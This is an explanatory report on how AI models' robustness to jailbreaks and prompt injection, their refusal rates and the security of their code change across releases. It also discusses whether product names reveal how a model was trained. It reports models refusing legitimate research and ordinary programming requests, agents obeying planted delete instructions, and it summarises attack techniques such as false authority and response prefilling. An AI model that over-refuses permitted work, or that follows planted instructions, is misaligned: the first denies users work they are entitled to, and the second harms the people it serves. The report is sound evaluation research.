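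A second change in the test may have contributed to that reversal. The judges saw only the responses that the scorer had flagged during the attack. For tree search, Qwen3.7 Max scored the attacks on the first two models, but the attacker model scored its own attacks on Fable 5.1. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the tree-search successes flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5 and 54.4% for Opus 4.8. The new scorer may have passed fewer doubtful responses on to the judges, in which case Fable 5.1's rates under the loose rules are too low. Fable 5.1's responses may also have been more clearly harmful. Under persuasion, where the scorer stayed the same, the confirmed share also rose, from 54.1% for Fable 5 to 71.8% for Fable 5.1.

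Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand. Franco read a small sample of Fable 5.1's responses to persuasion on which all five judges had agreed. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied the substance anyway, for instance by listing manipulation tactics as things to watch out for. Franco counts these as jailbreaks. That makes sense when the list would be just as useful to an attacker, but is less clear when the material is common in books on abusive relationships. Whether such responses count matters because psychological manipulation was Fable 5.1's worst subcategory, with 45.6% of attempts succeeding.

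### Different weaknesses in different releases

The overall rates conceal large differences between kinds of request. These figures again combine tree search and persuasion:

| Kind of request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Hate speech, bias and similar | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |

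Both Fable releases were much safer than Opus 4.8 on malware, but Fable 5.1 was the worst of the three on fraud. Fable 5 was the most vulnerable to misinformation attacks, which succeeded 21.7% of the time.

This pattern could arise if Anthropic focused on the most dangerous subjects and let the newer model answer more freely on others, but the results can't show whether it did so deliberately. Franco notes that a model tuned to be less evasive will score worse on a test like this, partly for reasons unrelated to its safety training.

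### A leaderboard that found no jailbreaks

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a test in which Fable 5 appeared to do much better. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that they found no universal jailbreak for it. They define a universal jailbreak as a single attack method that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

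The researchers collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, false authority and text encodings, mostly from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they eliminated weak attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24 others, and finally on 54 of the domain's full set of 72.

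Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hand-built set contained 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the FAR.AI post, finding one by this method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

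This is compatible with Franco's 2.72% for Fable 5, mainly because a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests, while Franco counted each request separately. Suppose each of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks succeeded on a random 5% of requests. Each attack would have about a 0.04% chance of passing the first stage in a given domain, so about 3 of the 7,500 combinations of attack and domain would get through. Each of those would have less than a one in a billion chance of passing the second stage. The leaderboard would show zero universal jailbreaks, even though 5% of all attempts had produced harmful answers.

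The two studies also used different attacks. FAR.AI excluded any method that adapts to the target's responses, because such methods cost too much to run at this scale. Franco's tree search, which is an adaptive method, accounted for 393 of the 426 successes against Fable 5 in the matched comparison. The two studies' results are consistent for fixed attacks, since Franco's static obfuscation succeeded against Fable 5 in only 17 of 46,956 attempts.

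Franco's and FAR.AI's results also mostly agree on subject matter. In cybersecurity, the only category clearly in both, Franco recorded only four successes against Fable 5 in about 1,450 attempts. Most of Fable 5's failures were on subjects FAR.AI didn't test, such as misinformation and hate speech. FAR.AI's published results don't cover Fable 5.1, so they are no evidence for or against the decline Franco found.

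### What a count of zero can hide

Timm and colleagues also tested the previous release from three of the companies. They found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the same result as for the newer Claude and GPT models. Robustness may still have changed between releases. Franco found that Opus 4.8 was about twice as easy to jailbreak as Fable 5 overall, and about 30 times as easy on cybersecurity requests. Both models score zero on FAR.AI's measure because neither is weak enough for a fixed attack to work on most of a domain.

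The zeros also don't rule out undiscovered attacks. When none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, a 95% interval for the true share of universal jailbreaks still extends to about 0.4%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks could exist without any appearing in the sample.

The test conditions differed somewhat between releases. Timm and colleagues tested the older models in the week of 29 June and the newer ones in the week of 13 July, when they also allowed longer outputs. Opus 4.8 ran at its second-highest reasoning level throughout, while Fable 5 ran at a medium level in the first stage. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower level should have put Fable 5 at a disadvantage, but Timm and colleagues still recorded no universal jailbreaks against it.

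The comparison between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 is more informative because both models had some universal jailbreaks and both ran at a high reasoning level. In biology, 10 of the hand-built attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall.

The improvement in biology is less certain than it looks. Human reviewers checked 600 responses and found that the automated evaluator had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would register as a success on only about 67% of them, which is below the 75% threshold. The evaluator must have missed a smaller share for the 10 attacks that reached the threshold on Grok 4.3. But a modest change in how Grok 4.5 words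 its answers could push attacks below the threshold without making the answers any safer.

### Scores that move between months

F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, publishes another public ranking, based on a monthly score called CASI on which higher means safer. In August 2026, Grok 4.3 scored 70.28 and Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, which looks like a steep decline from one release to the next.

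A month earlier, however, F5 Labs (2026) had given Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, and compared with that, Grok 4.5 would be a large improvement. Grok 4.3's score had risen by 54 points in a month under the same model name, more than twice the gap between the two releases in August. F5 Labs may have changed its attacks or its scoring, or xAI may have changed the system it serves under that name. Readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

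The same caution applies to OpenAI's models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) list GPT-5.4 at 95.42 in May, while GPT-5.5 entered the ranking at 65.35. In the update that introduced GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 to 74.73 without a new release. Whatever lowered Nano's score could also explain some of the apparent drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Comparing models within one month's ranking avoids this problem, though a reader would still need to know that both models faced the same attacks.

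### An old jailbreak that still worked

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, provides the clearest case of a weakness that persisted in a new release. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model resisted none of them.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's own API in May 2026. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A jailbreak written for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media worked on 100% of the requests without any changes, and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, one that invented a user with special authorisation and one that inserted text at the start of the model's response,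 each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the safeguards failed to address a publicly known weakness. They report no matching test of V3.2, so V4-Pro could still be more robust in general. An attack success rate near 100% would also hide most differences between the two models. Still, V4-Pro lacked the advantage that newer releases usually have against old, public attacks.

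A vendor's comparison needs to include attacks. V4-Pro refused every plain request, so it would have received the best possible score on a test that used only those.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Most of these studies measure how often an attack works. Another measure is how much work an expert needs to find a working attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models in partnership with major developers, Davies reports that his team has jailbroken every frontier model it tested, but that doing so has become much harder. Recording only whether the team succeeded would not show this change.

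Timm and colleagues also write that the latest safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI are much more robust than those of earlier models, and credit more than a year of work on layered defences. They base this on other testing by their team and others, since the leaderboard goes back only one release. Their claim is consistent with Franco's results if robustness improves over the long term but sometimes drops between releases. A customer who upgrades could therefore still get a less robust model.

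To make such setbacks visible, Cisco recommends publishing attack success rates for each family of attack with every model release, and holding back deployments when resistance to the most effective attacks gets worse. Reporting only one family can hide a much larger increase in another. In Franco's results, the attack success rate rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 by a factor of 1.7 under tree search and by a factor of 18 under persuasion, which needs only one prompt and no feedback.

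## Prompt injection, refusals and insecure code across releases

Many customers care less about jailbreaks than about other kinds of safety, such as whether an AI agent ignores planted instructions or whether the code a model writes is secure. Researchers who compared successive releases on several such behaviours found that newer models do better on some and worse on others.

### Planted instructions in longer conversations

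Leong tested prompt injection on 37 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model added one response to pre-written conversations. An instruction to delete files appeared in a memory record, a tool result, a queue of legitimate tasks, or a memory update that followed two harmless turns. The attack succeeded if the model called the delete tool. Nobody has replicated these results or Leong's others.

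| Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.x era | 80–100% |
| GPT-5.x | 0–82% |
| GPT-5.6 variants | 0–72% |
| Gemini 2.5 series and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80–100% |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | 2.5% or less |
| Eight Anthropic models | 0% |

Google's models changed the most, from nearly always failing to almost never failing. Release date can't fully explain this, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer than the 2.5 series and did just as badly. It belongs to Google's cheapest tier, so its size may matter too. OpenAI's newer models vary so widely that a customer moving from a GPT-4.x model to a GPT-5.x model might see the failures disappear or hardly decrease.

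Some of the older models' failures had little to do with the attack. Leong reran the conversations with the planted text replaced by a notice that verification had failed. In the memory-update conversation, which ends with a request to "proceed with the scheduled maintenance", GPT-4.1-mini still called the delete tool in every trial, and GPT-4.1 did so in 18%. Because GPT-4.1-mini deletes files even without a planted instruction, its failures in that conversation are weak evidence that it follows such instructions.

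### Many responses to few prompts

Leong collected 41,455 responses from only 44 distinct prompts. Each of the four conversations had ten wordings of the attack and one version without it. On average, each model answered each attack prompt about 14 times. These repeated answers show how consistently a model responds to those ten wordings, but they are a poor guide to how it would respond to a new wording.

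One of Leong's calculations shows how much the upper bound on a deletion rate depends on whether the responses are independent. With the planted text removed from the memory record or the tool result, no model deleted anything in 10,245 responses. If those responses were independent, a 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.03%. But they came from 74 pairings of a model with a conversation. If a share q of such pairings led to deletions, the chance of seeing none in 74 would be (1 − q)^74, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 4%. That bound is more than 100 times higher than the first, and even 4% is optimistic because the 74 pairings share just two prompts.

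Each Anthropic model gave about twice as many responses as each of the other models, which also distorts the averages. The success rate is 31.2% when all responses to attacks are pooled and 45.2% (interval 32.1% to 58.6%) when each model has equal weight.

The zero for Anthropic's models has two possible explanations. The models may recognise that the planted instruction has no authority, or they may seldom call the delete tool in this set-up, whatever the instruction. Leong did not include an authorised deletion in this test, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's content filter also stopped 255 responses, all from Claude Opus 5. It stopped 238 of that model's 250 responses to the task-queue attack, so the model's zero on that attack mostly measures the filter.

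Another of Leong's experiments suggests Anthropic's models are not immune. A tool result asked for a deletion in a folder that the software allowed the agent to clear, and three models made the deletion in 31 of 42 trials. When Leong raised the limit on output length, the count rose to 36, with Claude Sonnet 5 making all five extra deletions. The low rates for the newer Gemini Flash models need the same caution as Anthropic's rate of zero, because Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had failed to make even authorised deletions in one of Leong's earlier set-ups.

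Tests with more varied tasks give less extreme results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. But GPT-5-Nano, a small model from the same generation as GPT-5, had a lower rate than both, at 8.4%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2%, but a spending cap had cut its runs short, so *INFUSE* warns against reading this result as robustness.

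*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent act and also meet rules about concealment. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model with a 0% attack success rate on 40 fixed prompts might still have failed if that many people had been writing new ones.

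### Fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Only some prompts should be refused, so a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows what the prompts were.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared four pairs of successive models on 726 adversarial prompts, half text-only and half combining text with an image. Human raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) and marked generic refusals, in which the model simply declined to help. The table gives shares of all ratings, calculated from the study's counts.

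| Older and newer model | Generic refusals | Any harm | Moderate harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

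Ford and colleagues count any rating above 1 as a successful attack, and conclude that both GPT and Claude became more vulnerable. For GPT, that conclusion depends on the threshold, because "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4.0% to 13.9% while "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. GPT-5 seems to have replaced many flat refusals with answers that raters found harmless or slightly harmful. Claude got worse under either threshold.

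The change in the attack success rate against GPT also depends on the type of prompt. The rate fell from 30% to 26% on text prompts but rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images, so a text-only test would have missed the increase.

Seventeen people rated the older models and a different group of twelve rated the newer ones, and raters agreed much less about GPT-5 than about GPT-4o. The second group may have applied the refusal label more narrowly, although it used that label in 40% of its ratings of Qwen Omni. The change of raters could easily explain differences of one or two percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 62.8% to 0.4%.

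Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm ratings to frequent refusals, but their counts don't support this. Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused about a fifth as often as GPT-4o and still received fewer harmful ratings. In about 76% of its ratings, the response engaged with the prompt and the rater found no harm.

### Why refusal and robustness move apart

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured two kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that it answers unsafely. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.03). If models differed only in how cautious they were, those with more over-refusal would have less harmful compliance.

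| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

A model that reacts to alarming words instead of to what the user wants can often make both errors. Llama-2, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which is an ordinary way to stop a program. Such refusals annoy programmers, and an attacker may still get past the model by avoiding the alarming words.

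The correlation is uncertain because harmful compliance is hard to judge. Scores from two judge models had a correlation of 0.99 on over-refusal but only 0.36 on harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. Judging errors could hide a real relationship, but the differences between models in the table are far larger than this gap between judges.

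Refusals have also risen from one release to the next. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 the same 141 biology prompts, five times each. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had usually refused. According to *RefusalBench*, the newly refused prompts were legitimate research, and detection of harmful prompts did not improve. *RAW* (2026) examined records of earlier real conversations and found that refusals of the riskiest prompts rose and then partly fell across OpenAI's dated GPT-4 versions of 2023 and early 2024.

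Later Claude releases refused less often. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, the refusal rate fell from 80.2% for Claude Fable 5 to 40.9% for Fable 5.1, and from 64.0% for Opus 5 to 41.4% for Opus 5.5. Nearly all of these refusals came with a message about restrictions on cyber content, so Anthropic may have loosened a filter without making the models themselves less likely to refuse.

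Refusals can also depend on the interface. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website and never refused through the API. Someone who tested one release on the website and the next through the API could mistake this difference for a change between releases.

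### Conversations with people in distress

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, many users protested that newer models had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, suicidal thoughts and attachment to an AI companion. Each model went through each conversation five times, and a judge model scored every response from 1 to 10.

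Three of the scores matter most here. Empathy measures how well the response recognises and reflects the user's feelings. Crisis detection measures how well it detects and responds to signs of danger. Advice safety measures how well it avoids harmful advice, or advice that should come from a professional.

| Score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
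| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy hardly differed (p = 0.115), while crisis detection improved and advice safety declined. The overall score did not change significantly because the two shifts partly offset each other.

Averaging scores over a conversation also obscured the most serious failure. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm in the opening turns of one conversation, GPT-4o's crisis-detection score fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. GPT-4o caught up once the user had made the danger explicit. GPT-5-mini did worse in a conversation about panic attacks, scoring 7.64 for advice safety against GPT-4o's 9.68.

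These results are preliminary. The first author's company makes the scoring software, and nobody has checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The statistical tests treat the 70 conversations per model as independent, but they are five repeats of 14 scripts, so the p-values are smaller than they should be. The study also compares a full-size model with two small ones, so size could explain some of the difference. The low score in the self-harm conversation is still worth following up, because readers can check those transcripts without relying on an average.

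### Insecure code

A model can write insecure code without being attacked. A user who asks for an ordinary function may get one that works but that an attacker could exploit. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families, including three successive versions of each family's main model. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness.

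Their main measure is the gap between the rate of working code and the rate of code that is both working and secure. With one attempt per task, this is the share of programs that work but are insecure. With 50 attempts, it is the share of tasks for which the model produces at least one working program but no working program that is secure. Extra attempts help the developer here, whereas in a jailbreak test they help the attacker.

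The number of attempts can change the result a great deal. If b of a model's 100 programs for a task are both working and secure, the chance that a random 50 of them include at least one such program is

1 − C(100 − b, 50) / C(100, 50)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with only one good program in 100 scores 1% on that task with one attempt and 50% with 50 attempts. The one-attempt measure reflects what a developer usually gets, and the 50-attempt measure reflects whether the model can write a secure version at all.

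The table shows how much the gap has changed since each family's first version, in percentage points. A negative number means the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant. Z.ai is a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

| Family | Middle version, 1 attempt | Newest version, 1 attempt | Middle version, 50 attempts | Newest version, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
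| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| Google | −6.5 | −2.7* | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| Qwen | +0.5* | −5.0 | +7.4 | −3.3* |
| Z.ai | −1.4* | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |

Google made clear progress from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro by the 50-attempt measure, but not by the one-attempt measure. The one-attempt result is less discouraging than it looks, because users still got far more code that was secure. The share of Google's programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were also secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two shares stayed similar.

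Comparing only two versions can also mislead. With 50 attempts, Qwen's gap widened by 7.4 points between the first and middle versions, then narrowed by 10.7. Comparing only the first pair would have shown a decline, while comparing only the second would have shown rapid improvement. Qwen's middle version was also a specialised coding model, so the versions may not form a single line of development. OpenAI's gap narrowed up to GPT-5 but did not narrow further with GPT-5.6 Sol.

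An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude Sonnet but not for Llama, which suggested that open-weight models might be falling behind on security. But de Moura and colleagues found that each of the five open-weight families they studied had narrowed the gap on at least one of the two measures by its newest version, so Llama was probably not representative of open-weight models.

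Some weaknesses came back even as the totals improved. GPT-4o had no failures on out-of-bounds reads, a memory error common in C, but OpenAI's newest models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models, though Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. For a search task, the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that was more sophisticated but easier to attack. Earlier models searched for the user's exact text, while the newer ones treated it as a regular expression, a type of search pattern that can take so long to match that it ties up a server.

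### Whether newer is safer and families stay the same

The code study best supports the idea that newer models are safer, since the newest version in each of the seven families wrote more secure working code than the first. But those versions were between about six months and two years apart, and customers often upgrade one release at a time. In upgrades of that size, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the common weaknesses, and Franco found that Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.

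"Safer" has no clear meaning for refusals and advice, because a model can fail by helping too much or too little. A new release may reduce one failure while increasing the other, as with Opus 4.7's extra refusals and GPT-5-mini's extra advice. A vendor could fairly claim an improvement if one kind of error fell and the other did not rise, which requires measuring both.

Some evidence suggests that each model family has a stable safety character. In both generations of models that Ford and colleagues tested, Claude had the lowest harm ratings and Pixtral the highest. The competition's organisers concluded that robustness to prompt injection depended more on a model's family and training method than on its general ability. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise conclude that refusals vary less within families than between them. Three generations of small Qwen models refused between 2.7% and 3.3% of harmless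 prompts about social groups, while the small Llama models always refused more.

The small Llama models had refusal rates of 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6% in successive generations, but the paper omits the 17.1% figure when it discusses stability. Differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), partly because the test covered so few generations.

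The larger Llama-3.3-70B fits the pattern even less well. It refused only 2.0% of the same prompts, less than any Qwen model in the audit. On a different benchmark, it answered 4.4% of harmful prompts unsafely, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Predictions based on the smaller Llama models would have overestimated its refusals and underestimated its unsafe answers.

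## What a product name says about how a model was trained

Predictions of this kind assume that models with a shared name have a shared origin, and people often assume the same about successive releases. Franco writes in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), another version of the paper on three Claude models, that the "generational improvement" from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 "did not carry forward to the point release", meaning Fable 5.1. The terms come from ordinary software, where version 5.1 of a program is usually version 5.0's code with some edits. For a language model, they suggest that Anthropic trained Fable 5 a little more and made it easier to jailbreak in the process.

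That conclusion needs an argument with three steps:

1. Model B follows model A in a series of names.
2. The vendor therefore made B by training A further.
3. A difference in robustness between A and B therefore shows what the added training did.

The measured rates for the two releases are enough for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, whatever the models' history. This argument matters to someone who wants to explain a change, or to guess whether an attack on A will also work on B. Both depend on training lineage, which is the weights, data and training steps a developer used to make a model.

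### Four relations behind similar names

Two releases may have the same weights and differ only in the vendor's filters, system prompts or settings. Any difference in robustness then comes from these rather than from training.

One release may be a further-trained version of the other, as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct is of Qwen-2.5-7B. Alternatively, both releases may start from the same unreleased base model and go through separate safety training, in which case release B can't have lost release A's safety training because it never had it.

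The vendor may have trained a new model from random weights, using a similar recipe. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two research models, pythia-6.9b and pythia-6.9b-deduped, that were trained independently, the second on a version of the data without duplicates. Someone could wrongly infer from the names that one is an edited copy of the other.

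Finally, releases with the same brand name may have little else in common. The software company Writer sells a series of models called Palmyra. According to *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), Writer's technical report on Palmyra x6 lists GLM-5.2, another developer's model, as the base model. So x6 did not start from Palmyra X5, although the names are consecutive. Writer may have used some of its own fine-tuning data for both, but a customer who assumed x6 was an improved X5 would be wrong about most of its training.

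One brand can cover several of these relations at once. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests a method for detecting descent, and counts Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as related to Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated to it. Google's newest names are even less informative. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which replace the older Pro and Flash labels. The names don't indicate whether any two of these models share weights.

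### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the clearest documented case of two products sharing weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. A footnote in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, gives the safeguards as the reason for the two names.

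The arrangement has continued. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company saying the same about the pair it released on 9 November.

Safeguards alone can change test results a lot. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, and the gap between them comes from classifiers that detect such requests. Someone who knew only the names and scores might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to be worse at hacking.

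Fable 5's score matched Opus 4.8's because Opus 4.8 was writing the answers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, Opus 4.8 responds instead, and the user gets a notice. The name Fable 5 therefore covers the output of two models. Anthropic reported at launch that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A jailbreak test could trigger it far more often, since testers send the kind of request the classifiers are designed to flag.

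Fable 5 can also run in a mode that blocks flagged requests, which Anthropic used for some of its cybersecurity tests. Franco's results look more like blocking, because Fable 5 returned many empty responses. If Opus 4.8 had answered the flagged requests, the two models' rates on cybersecurity would probably have been much closer. Anyone who tests a model with a fallback should record which model wrote each answer.

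### Fable 5 is not the next Opus

Anthropic places Fable and Mythos in a separate tier above Opus, so Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are not successive releases in one line, although their numbers make them look that way, especially when a table lists them in that order. The first model in the higher tier was Claude Mythos Preview, which a limited group received in April 2026, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5 as an upgrade to it. The Opus line continued separately, with Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September.

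In the product line, Opus 5 succeeds Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 succeeds Mythos Preview, which the public could never test. Franco's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is useful to a customer choosing between them, but the models differ in tier as well as release date. They may differ in size and cost, and Fable 5 launched with new classifiers. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about whether Anthropic's safety training improved between the two releases.

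Being in the same tier doesn't show that one model was built from another, either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) calls Sonnet 4.6 the new model's predecessor and compares their performance. "Predecessor" here describes a place in the product range, as it does when a car maker uses it for last year's model, even if the new car has a different engine.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the pair "a new large language model", although of the version changes, the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 most resembles a small update. The card's training section describes pretraining on a large body of text, followed by further training to make the model a helpful assistant, and names no earlier model as a starting point. "New" could mean that Anthropic pretrained the model from scratch, or that it changed an existing base enough to count as new.

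Other documents give hints that are hard to read:

- Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and according to TecAdmin, so does Fable 5.2. The two may share a pretrained base. Anthropic may also have run pretraining again on data that ended in the same month.
- In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5, the entry under "Model dependencies" is "Not applicable". If that field covers every earlier model whose weights Anthropic might have reused, the entry rules out descent from Opus 4.8. If it covers only models that are already on the market, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 could still share an unreleased base.

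For Anthropic's models, the public record shows which pairs have the same weights but not whether one numbered release was developed from another. The Palmyra case shows that inferring a model's descent from its name can give the wrong answer.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning systems under one name

Users and hosting companies can often switch a model's reasoning off. Different companies host the same open-weight model and choose different settings. Parikh checked 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such hosts. Eleven reasoned on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did on 38%.

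Reasoning tends to make jailbreaks harder, so two testers could get different attack success rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash if their requests went to hosts with different reasoning settings. If one tested in spring and the other in autumn, they could easily mistake the difference for an effect of retraining.

Some vendors don't let customers turn reasoning off. TecAdmin reports that Fable 5.2, for example, always reasons. Comparing it with an older model that allows both settings requires switching reasoning on in the older model, and even then the two may reason for different lengths of time.

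### When descent is known

Even if a vendor confirms that it trained B from A, a difference in robustness could have causes other than the training, because the vendor may also have changed other parts of the served system when it released B.

Anthropic changed the safeguards between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 lets every customer search source code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic adjusted its classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Looser classifiers could explain part of the rise in successful jailbreaks that Franco measured, but probably not the rise in subjects such as fraud and manipulation, which these classifiers don't target.

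Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 avoids much of this problem, since neither has the strictest filters. Anthropic ran that comparison on its standard safety tests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. This is fairly good evidence that the model itself changed. It is also roughly consistent with the large increase that Franco found under single-message persuasion, though Anthropic's tests used different requests and judges.

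Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer website, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Developers using the API may leave out such instructions, so the same weights could be safer on the website than in a developer's product.

Even a clean comparison of weights doesn't isolate one training step, because a vendor may change the pretraining data, the examples of refusals, the reward for being helpful and the amount of training between two releases. Measuring the effect of one change requires training two copies from the same starting weights, one with the change and one without, and testing both behind the same safeguards. Academic researchers can do this with open-weight models, but only the vendor can do it with a closed model.

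### Tests that look for a parent

When a vendor doesn't disclose which model its own was built from, researchers can look for evidence in the model's responses. Most of this work aims to catch companies that fine-tune somebody else's model and claim to have built their own. The same work would also help with security, because a flaw in one model may be present in every model made from it.

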